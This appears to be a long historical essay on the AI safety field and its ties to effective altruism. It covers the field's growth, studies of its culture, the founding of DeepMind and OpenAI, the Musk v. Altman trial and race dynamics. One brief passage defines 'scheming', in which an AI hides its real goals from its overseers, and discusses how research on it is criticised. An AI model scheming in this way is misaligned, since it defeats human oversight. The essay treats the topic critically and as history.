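The usual estimate of the field's size comes from adding up the staff of organisations known to work on AI safety. By this estimate, 300 people worked in technical research and 100 in other work in 2022. By 2025 the figures were about 600 and 500, so the total had almost tripled.

The count probably understates the number of researchers. It includes 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, for example, though a staff member put the number closer to 18, and it omits academics who work on safety without using the label. *Safety Research & Resources*, another page of the same wiki, attributes to 80,000 Hours an estimate of "several thousand people", including staff at AI companies and universities.

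The 500 people in non-technical work include 50 at the European Union's AI Office and 15 at the AI Now Institute, which works largely on corporate power and present harms. EA did not create either organisation, so the field's growth is not the same as the growth of EA's part of it.

A project funded by a BlueDot grant used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. It counted nine papers on AI safety in 2019, or 0.3 percent of that year's papers, and 999 in 2026, or 8.3 percent, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a connection with a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available.

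The share of safety papers connected to a fixed list of organisations fell from more than half to about 16 percent. The true share may be higher, because the search left out other organisations and could miss acknowledgements deep in a paper. But the list also included Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which have their own reasons to do this research. Across all years, 120 of the 2,328 safety papers, about 5 percent, acknowledged Open Philanthropy, while 10 acknowledged the next philanthropic funder. Open Philanthropy was by far the most important donor, but most of the recent growth came from researchers with no visible funding from it. Some of them may still have chosen the subject because of a book or a course, which acknowledgements would not usually show.

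### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

Ahmed became interested in the community as a graduate student at Berkeley, where she noticed a tightly clustered, not quite mainstream group of people at AI events. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and her colleagues decided to study it in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was about to boost it. With Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, she published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in April 2024.

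In their qualitative study, Ahmed and her colleagues wanted to know which social, intellectual and organisational practices hold the community together. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk have merged into a single epistemic community, a group whose members share values and methods for deciding what counts as knowledge.

The paper examines four sites where this happens, according to the summary published by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy. One is online community-building through career advice and forums, where newcomers pick up a vocabulary and a set of priorities. Another is forecasting, which turns speculation about AGI into dates and probabilities that others can quote. The other two are research papers and prize competitions.

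Prizes can attract people who would never join a forum. A 2022 competition offered $20,000 for short arguments that would persuade people to take AI risk seriously. A later one, SafeBench, offered $250,000 for new ways to measure the safety of AI models. Sponsors choose the question, and entrants may spend months on a problem they would otherwise have ignored.

Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the sites reinforce each other. The Harvard students' questions on Metaculus are a small example, since their group both recruited people and produced forecasts. Members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations take the community's assumptions with them.

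In her interview with Hendrix, she said the FTX Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching to do research. Some of them regarded this as an ordinary grant and never asked what the donor wanted. Other people told her, "I don't agree with all the ideas, but I really like the community." Accepting a grant or having friends in the community is therefore not good evidence of what someone believes.

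The study can show how the practices fit together and how a newcomer might come to share the community's views, but not how many people each site recruits, what they would have done otherwise, or whether the community is wrong about AI. Most new sciences train students, set prizes and circulate drafts among friends, so we would learn more from these practices if the study had compared them with those of another young field.

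The study's route to publication is also slightly awkward. It appeared in First Monday's special issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), which was for papers critical of the AI industry that had struggled to get published. Earlier reviewers had complained that some of these papers were too negative or generalised too much. The contributors reviewed each other's work, in what one editor called a "supportive peer review process". The editors asked for the earlier criticisms and considered them, but a study of an insular community would be more convincing if reviewers from outside the authors' own circle had approved it.

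Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, had already used the idea of an epistemic community to explain why activism succeeds. He works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is close to the people Ahmed studied, but he applied the idea to AI researchers in general. He thinks such groups persuade governments most easily when an issue is new and technical and the group is more united than its opponents. If he is right, the close-knit culture that worries Ahmed is also a reason for the community's influence.

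### Why so much of it happened outside universities

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on AI and racism, calls the field "dynamic, yet insular" and notes that it grew up mainly outside universities. Transformer, which is much closer to the field, makes a similar criticism. Its writer found that researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have friends, colleagues and partners at the companies whose models they study. This makes it easy to mistake agreement among friends for independent confirmation.

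Transformer gives the example of research on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real goals from the people who oversee it. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this work with studies from 50 years earlier that claimed apes had learned human language. Many of those claims came from researchers who wanted to believe them. Summerfield and his colleagues did not dismiss the danger, but they worried that a small group of authors who already expected AGI soon might likewise read too much into a model's behaviour.

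There is also a little evidence about how often outsiders check the field's results. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations properly. The sample is tiny, and Navaie assessed it alone. New papers also can't usually cite replications of their own results, because nobody has had time to attempt them.

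The main reply to the criticism is that universities did not want the subject. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". As late as 2021, *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* called AI safety a "nascent" community with no independent conference, though it had workshops at the large conferences. Public agencies paid for little of the work. People who wanted to study AGI risk around 2010 therefore had few academic jobs to apply for, and private donors were an obvious alternative.

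This explains how the field began better than how it developed later. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Yet when Krueger asked researchers outside universities in 2023 why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. Some academics in language research complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, keep rediscovering existing methods.

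Speed is a better excuse for skipping peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in other fields. Someone who expects AGI within two years has an obvious reason not to wait for reviewers, but also more reason to want their mistakes found, since there will be little time to correct them.

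In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure a different kind of isolation, between AI safety and AI ethics. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study existing harms, such as bias and a lack of accountability. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model also judged relevant. About 45 percent of these used only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords, and fewer than 10 percent both.

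In the study, 83.1 percent of collaborations on papers were between people from the same camp. If authors in two camps of similar size chose partners at random, the figure would be about 50 percent.

The real separation is probably smaller than this suggests. An author's label depends on the words in their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they often get the same label automatically. Many authors also belong to neither camp, since 51 percent of the 4,564 people with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists. The separate figures of 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics produce the overall 83.1 percent only if every collaboration is between people assigned to a camp. The calculation must therefore have left out the mixed authors, who are the most likely to work across the divide, or assigned each of them to one side.

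A second measure, the number of co-authors needed to connect two people, gives a more moderate result. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 percent of the pairs of one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. They also say that cross-field work depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0 percent of the shortest routes between the camps. But the same people were on 52.9 percent with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration arises because a few prolific authors connect almost any research network, not because of the divide between safety and ethics.

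The analysis leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much EA-linked research appears, and many of its safety papers are by people with no tie to the movement. So although it is decent evidence that people who write about safety collaborate less than they might with people who write about ethics, it doesn't measure how isolated effective altruists are.

### A book, two conferences and two letters

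Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, before Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI. Bostrom had already described a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. The book developed such worries over several hundred pages, in the careful style of academic philosophy, and made them respectable to people who would never have read LessWrong. Elon Musk recommended it that August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The book's reception also helped change Karnofsky's mind. In this case, Bostrom mainly influenced EA's donors, rather than the other way round.

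The Future of Life Institute organised most of what followed. Its founders included Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, and it shared people and donors with EA but was not an EA organisation. The table shows its three main public efforts and one by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit founded in 2022. The third column lists the organisers' important donors around that time, who did not necessarily fund that particular effort.

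| Event | Organiser | Important donors to the organiser | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico conference and open letter, January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Tallinn, then Musk and Open Philanthropy | Over 8,000 people, including Stephen Hawking, Musk, Stuart Russell and DeepMind's founders |
| Asilomar conference and principles, January 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy | Several thousand, including Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis |
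| Letter calling for a pause, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Vitalik Buterin | More than 30,000, including Bengio, Russell and Musk |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | More than 350 at first, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei |

The 2015 letter called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and came with a list of research questions. People could sign it without believing that AI might kill anyone, which helps to explain the 8,000 signatures. Musk's gift to the institute and money from Open Philanthropy then paid for 37 research projects. Reports from the institute's conference helped to change Karnofsky's mind.

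The institute held its next conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to agree on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. Blue and Hogan (2024) point out that the institute also copied the 1975 meeting's invitation-only format. They argue that it inherited some of the problems of letting experts settle among themselves how society should govern a technology. Belfield judges the results more favourably. He notes that over a dozen other sets of AI principles followed and thinks the activism of 2015 helped set the terms of later debates.

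The letter of March 2023 was much more specific, asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading companies stopped. In 2021 Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum network, had given the institute cryptocurrency worth far more than Musk's donations, but some press reports still described Musk's foundation as its main funder, relying on an entry in a European Union register.

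Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It left out how AI might cause extinction and what anyone should do about it, so people who disagreed about both could sign. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament.

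The extinction statement has the clearest connection with EA money of the four efforts. Open Philanthropy had given the Center more than $5 million, and FTX's administrators later went to court for records of another $6.5 million that the Center had received from FTX. This money paid for an organisation that could write the statement and collect signatures, but it did not pay the signatories, whose standing gave the statement its effect.

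### What changed three scientists' minds?

Support from Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio made concern about AGI risk hard to dismiss as an outsiders' hobby. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. If EA persuaded them, that would be among its most important achievements. One way to check is to compare when each man had contact with the movement with when his views changed.

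Russell's concern is older than EA. The first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, in 1995, included a section on what would happen if AI research succeeded. A later edition, published around the time Giving What We Can began, discussed Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI. In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls a 2013 talk in which he suggested that the arrival of superintelligent AI would be the biggest event in humanity's future. He also signed a newspaper article on the danger with Hawking, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek a few months before *Superintelligence* came out.

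Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to help Russell start the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016. He had already expressed concern about AI risk in public, so the grant cannot have caused that concern, but it very likely helped him do more about it, since the Center hired researchers and trained students. The rationalist community is more likely than EA to have influenced his ideas, because he was citing Yudkowsky years before the grant.

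Bengio had much contact with the movement before he changed his mind. He signed the Asilomar principles in 2017, and that year Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for AI safety research by him and his colleagues. Krueger, who already worried about AGI risk, did his doctorate there. Yet Bengio says he did not take the danger seriously enough until early 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had thought human-level AI was decades away, and he has described thinking about the future of his children and grandson.

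Hinton had heard Bostrom's argument in person by November 2015, but he continued with his work. A New Yorker profile of Bostrom from that month describes a conversation in which Hinton told him that he did not expect AGI before 2070. Hinton also doubted that people would use it well, but said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI. He said that recent language models had surprised him, and that he no longer thought AI would take 30 to 50 years to become more intelligent than people. He had also come to believe that digital systems might have an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it at once, while people have to teach each other slowly. He hadn't signed the pause letter, and he gave his warning four weeks before the Center for AI Safety published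 its statement, so he would evidently have spoken out without the statement.

These accounts come partly from the scientists themselves, who may prefer to credit evidence rather than a persistent colleague for changing their minds. But the dates support them. Bengio and Hinton knew of the argument for years without acting on it much, then changed their minds within months of seeing a large improvement in the technology. LeCun also signed the Asilomar principles and watched the same models improve, but he still rejects the idea that they are close to an existential threat. Exposure to the movement was clearly not enough to persuade a scientist, and Russell's case suggests that its money was not necessary.

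The earlier contacts may still have prepared Bengio and Hinton to see ChatGPT as a warning. When they became worried, they found well-developed arguments, younger researchers who had worked on the problem for years, and organisations ready to publicise what they said. EA donors had paid for much of this, and they also helped Bengio act on his new view. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safer AI systems, with support from Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. With his reputation he could probably have raised money elsewhere, but few other donors had already spent a decade looking for such projects.

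## Founding DeepMind and OpenAI to reach AGI first

Some of the people who worried most about AGI in the early 2010s went on to fund or found companies that intended to build it. Their reasoning, which comes down to "better us than them", has four premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever any one group decides.
2. Whoever builds it first will largely determine how it affects everyone else.
3. The people likely to get there first are less careful, or less well-meaning, than we are.
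4. We have a real chance of beating them, and trying will not make the race much more dangerous.

Little of this was established fact when OpenAI began in 2015. Google owned DeepMind and employed many of the field's best researchers, so there was a leader to worry about. But it was only a forecast that anyone would build AGI. The idea that being first was important came from theory, mainly Good's intelligence explosion and Bostrom's account of how one machine might outgrow all the others. If several companies reach AGI within months of each other and none gets far ahead, it matters much less who was first. The premise about carefulness is a judgement people make about themselves, and every competitor can make it sincerely.

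People seldom stated the fourth premise, but researchers at Bostrom's institute had already examined it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which precautions slow a team down and a careless winner may cause a disaster. They found that adding teams or increasing hostility between them can raise the risk.

### DeepMind's first investors

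In August 2010 Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, which the Singularity Institute organised and Peter Thiel supported. Hassabis was a neuroscientist and a former chess prodigy and video game designer. He, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were starting DeepMind in London, and few ordinary investors would have taken a plan to build AGI seriously. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel at a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis talked to Thiel about chess, which Thiel also played, and got a chance to present the company. Thiel and his venture firm then invested about £1.4 million.

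Legg considered the technology he was building extremely dangerous. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he ranked AI as the top risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

Two of the other early investors have given similar reasons. Jaan Tallinn has said that he invested in AI companies less for profit than to stay close to the people building AGI and to take the place of investors who cared less about safety. Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, which he thought might turn out badly, rather than to make a return. Thiel's reasons are less clear. As the Singularity Institute's main donor, he had certainly heard the case for worrying about AGI, but he was also a professional investor in ambitious technology.

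Investors who feared AGI helped fund one of the first serious companies that set out to build it, even if they only wanted to watch the company. Their money probably made more difference to DeepMind than it would have made to an ordinary start-up, because DeepMind had few other sources of funding in 2010.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. Musk had tried to arrange a rival offer because he did not want Google's co-founder Larry Page to control the technology. As conditions of the sale, DeepMind's founders required that Google not use their work for military purposes and that an ethics board oversee how Google used the technology.

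Google never published the names of the board's members. The board reportedly met only once, in the summer of 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's company SpaceX. Musk was a member, and he was already discussing a competitor to DeepMind with Sam Altman. DeepMind spent years asking for more legal independence, but Google ended those talks in 2021 and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023. DeepMind's founders had relied on the board to help them keep some control over AGI after the sale, but it had no visible power over Google.

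### "Someone other than Google"

Altman ran Y Combinator (YC), a firm that invests in start-ups. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

Three months later, on 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and researchers would be paid like start-up employees. Musk replied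 within two hours that it was probably worth a conversation.

Altman did not explain in this message why Google was a bad choice. He promised to follow and support all regulation, but the only reason he gave for starting was to keep Google from getting there first. He compared his plan to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists began work because they feared that Germany would get the atomic bomb first. Nearly all of them carried on after they learned that Germany was nowhere near it.

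In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement". The aim would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, which he thought was the safest version of the future. A foundation would own the technology, and five people would decide how to use it for the good of the world when that was unclear. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

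Both men were strikingly comfortable with five people, four of them billionaires, making such decisions. They worried that Google might control AGI, but their own plan also gave control to a very small group, which outsiders would have had no part in choosing.

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Musk had told Greg Brockman, one of its founders, to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, because the smaller sum would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. Musk promised to cover whatever others did not provide. He eventually gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

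On the morning of the announcement, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to all of OpenAI's recruits, and he proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote to Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was presumably thinking of Hassabis, who had expressed no such ambition. Musk's fear of what DeepMind might do with AGI was hard to separate from his wish to beat it, since both led him to hire faster and pay more.

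### How open should OpenAI be?

OpenAI's founders said in public that they would spread AI as widely as possible, so that nobody could monopolise it. Some rationalists thought this reckless. Within a week of the launch, Slate Star Codex ran a post asking whether AI should be open at all. On 2 January 2016 somebody sent Musk the link and warned him that publishing everything could increase the risk to the world. (The sender's name is missing from the court documents.)

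Musk forwarded the warning to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied the same morning. The post described a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. Sutskever accepted its reasoning that if this happens, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a great deal of hardware build the unsafe kind. He wrote that as AGI came closer, it would make sense "to start being less open". The "Open" in OpenAI's name, he explained, meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built. He thought it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup".

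Sutskever gave a safety reason for future secrecy and a competitive reason for present openness. OpenAI wasn't completely hiding the safety reason. In March 2016 Brockman planned to tell a *Wired* fact-checker that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. But a volunteer or donor who took the name "OpenAI" literally would have misunderstood the plan.

Secrecy also protects a company from competitors. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its size or how it was trained, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell from the decision alone which reason mattered more, because a company that cared only about competition would also have withheld those details.

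### Who would control AGI?

By mid-2017 OpenAI's leaders had decided they needed far more computing power than donations were likely to buy. In a July email Sutskever asked to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train neural networks, to 5,000. He thought developers could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware. He wrote that with enough money, OpenAI had a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

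OpenAI (2024) published these emails to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had a strong incentive to choose ones that embarrassed him. They still show that he and the other founders agreed that summer to set up a for-profit company. The founders then spent about six weeks arguing over who would run it.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50 and 60 percent of the shares. In September he outlined a board that would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people. OpenAI's summary quotes him as saying that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" and leaves out the rest of the sentence in his email, "but this will change quickly". He expected to end up with about a quarter of the influence on a board of 16.

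Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted Musk's terms. Instead, on 20 September, they wrote Musk and Altman a long letter. They said they had been careless about what control would mean for the world, because it had seemed arrogant to think seriously about succeeding. Under Musk's terms, he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They all feared that Hassabis might create one, the two wrote, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could do the same.

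They also doubted Altman, writing that they could not fully trust his judgement, did not understand why he wanted to be chief executive, and wondered whether AGI was really his main motive. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their own decisions.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

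The letter weakens the premise that careful people should reach AGI first, because it shows how hard it is to identify such people. Four people who shared the same fear had worked together for almost two years, yet they could not agree that any one of them would be safe in charge. Outsiders, who knew them less well, had even less reason to trust one of them with AGI.

In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wanted to attach it to Tesla, his car company, which could pay for the research. Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's AI work, had advised him that a laboratory too poor to compete might make things worse by publishing, since Google could copy its discoveries for free.

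Brockman argued for expanding OpenAI instead. He called the "moral high ground" its biggest tool and said that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, give governments unbiased advice, and put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he wrote. He also reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that these people were much more interested in investing than donating. I think someone can believe that safety matters and also find it useful for recruitment, but these two motives will rarely conflict until safety becomes expensive.

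Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. OpenAI sent Musk the announcement beforehand, and he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest.

### A model to deter rivals

By 2022 OpenAI had competitors besides Google. On 1 October that year, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman wrote to the board about publishing a language model that people could run on their own computers. It would be roughly as capable as GPT-3, which was then more than two years old. He wanted to do this soon, "before Stability or someone else does". Stability AI had just released a popular image generator that anyone could download. The passage became public during the trial, and Willison (2026) posted it that July.

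Altman's reasons for publishing a model were that it would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful ones and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The first reason might be a safety argument, since OpenAI could choose a fairly weak model and reduce demand for a stronger one. The second is a competitive aim. It could still serve safety if OpenAI was more careful than the newcomers, but Altman did not claim that in the passage.

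OpenAI apparently did not carry out the plan at the time. Its next downloadable language models came out in August 2025. The email is therefore good evidence of how Altman thought about rivals in 2022, but no evidence of whether the tactic works.

### What effective altruism contributed

Neither company was an EA project. DeepMind began before the movement had a name, and its link to Thiel came through the Singularity Institute. In 2023, Altman half-jokingly credited Yudkowsky with having done more than anyone else to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky considers OpenAI's founding a disaster. If Altman is even partly right, the rationalist community influenced the two companies' origins more than EA did, but with the opposite effect to the one the community wanted.

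Altman and Musk had both read Bostrom, and they knew people in the effective altruism (EA) movement. When Altman wrote a second blog post on machine intelligence in March 2015, he thanked Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Dario Amodei, among others, for reading drafts. While Musk was planning OpenAI, he sat on a panel about AI at the 2015 conference at Google that worried Dylan Matthews. Neither man belonged to the movement, though Musk has called MacAskill's philosophy a close match for his own. Altman has called EA an "incredibly flawed movement".

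EA money came later, with Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. The movement also had a small part in the argument over control. On 22 September 2017 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, reported Altman telling her that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit and might give substantially more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman had mentioned $100 million. This account is second-hand, and no such gift followed. If it is accurate, EA's largest funder was trying to keep OpenAI from becoming the kind of company it later became.

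People in effective altruism helped make worry about AGI respectable and commented on Altman's early writing about it. They probably did not cause him or Musk to start a company. Musk had invested in DeepMind before *Superintelligence* came out, and both men often started large projects.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its founding mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk's lawyer told the jury that the two men, with Microsoft's help, "stole a charity", while OpenAI's lawyer replied that everyone was in court because Musk "didn't get his way", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI also argued that Musk, who had founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, wanted to damage a competitor.

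Musk asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and award $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). That sum was almost 4,000 times what he had given OpenAI. He testified that he had supported a for-profit arm but objected to how it came to overshadow the nonprofit and enrich its leaders, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jurors did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

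The cut-off dates for Musk's three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury decided that any harm to him came before those dates. The jurors did not have to give reasons, but the old emails probably weakened his case. He had discussed a for-profit in 2017 and seen the announcement of one in 2019. His complaint to Altman that OpenAI's new valuation was "a bait and switch" came only in October 2022.

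The court thus never ruled on whether OpenAI abandoned its mission, but both sides have talked as if the verdict supported them. Musk said the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had looted the charity, and OpenAI's lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

Musk immediately said he would appeal, but he could not do so in the ordinary way because the judge had kept other claims for a second phase. On 19 May he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. She had not done so, and he had not filed a notice of appeal, by the time of Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which covers the case to at least 10 August. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still mentioned only his intention to appeal. Summer news reports of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit concerned a different lawsuit, in which xAI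 accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

The second phase is about competition. Musk and xAI argue, among other things, that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by restricting whom OpenAI's investors may fund. The judge has expressed doubt about these claims because competition in AI is so fierce, according to Mondaq, but she asked for fuller arguments before deciding. She also appointed a mediator in July. Musk's companies have a separate antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas, set for trial in March 2027.

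### Did the strategy speed up the race?

The judge's remark about fierce competition points to a problem with OpenAI's original plan. In 2015 Altman and Musk feared that one company was far ahead. By the time of the trial several companies were competing closely, and OpenAI had done much to cause this. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 led Google's managers to declare a "code red" and rush out their own chatbot. Google had built a similar system by 2021 but held it back, partly because it worried about false and offensive answers. In this case Google, the supposedly careless company, was more cautious than OpenAI, though it also had a profitable search business to protect.

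It is harder to say how much the race sped up AI development. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and computing power was getting cheaper, so somebody would very likely have trained large language models without OpenAI, though possibly later. A delay of even two or three years would have given safety researchers more time to work, but with weaker models to study in the meantime.

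Joining the race to make AGI safer can backfire if competition makes the labs hurry, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent if Google builds AGI first and 10 percent if a more careful newcomer does, and the newcomer has a 30 percent chance of winning. By joining, the newcomer reduces the overall risk from 20 percent to 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17 percent. But suppose competition makes both of them hurry, which adds 5 percentage points to the risk whoever wins. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × 15 = 22 percent, and the newcomer should have stayed out. With these numbers, joining is a mistake if haste adds more than 3 points.

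Defenders of the strategy reply that safety researchers need to work where people are building the most capable systems. They can point to a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. Nobody had to write a formula for a good backflip, which matters because people like Yudkowsky feared badly written goals. OpenAI later used the same method to get its language models to follow instructions.

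This was real progress, but it also helped turn an unreliable text generator into ChatGPT, the product that set off the rush. Safety research that makes a model more useful can speed up the race even if the researchers don't want it to. The 2017 experiments were also small enough for a well-funded nonprofit to run. Outside groups such as METR now test leading models without building their own, although they depend on the companies for access. The defence works best for research on dangers that appear only in the largest models. Even then, it assumes that someone would have built those models anyway, so it cannot prove the first premise.

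OpenAI's founders foresaw the danger of a race. In its 2018 Charter, the company promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. To keep this promise, OpenAI's leaders would have to decide that a rival was both ahead of them and trustworthy, the opposite of what most of them believed when they started. People who lost faith in OpenAI have tended to repeat the original argument and start another company. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic, Musk set up xAI the same month he signed the letter calling for a pause, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024.

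## Grants, board seats and shares: steering AI companies from inside

Effective altruists and their donors have mostly tried to influence AI companies that other people ran. They have used grants, board seats and shares, which give different kinds of power.

A donor can attach conditions to a grant but has no vote, and its influence fades once the company raises larger sums elsewhere. A director sees confidential information and votes on the biggest decisions, including who runs the company. But other directors can outvote her, and she has to serve the organisation rather than the donor who helped her get the seat. Shareholders own part of the company and can usually vote to elect its directors, but some companies sell shares that carry no votes, and any shareholder may later sell to someone with different aims.

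### A $30 million seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had responded by proposing that Karnofsky join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected the main benefits to come from this partnership rather than from the money.

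Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing the risk. Only OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to be explicitly trying to build such AI while doing leading research with top researchers. Open Philanthropy expected that a close relationship with one of them would help it learn about the field and make safety research more respectable. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage work on alignment and future policy problems.

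When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. Sutskever's January 2016 email to Musk, still private in 2017, suggests that OpenAI's leaders had come to accept secrecy.

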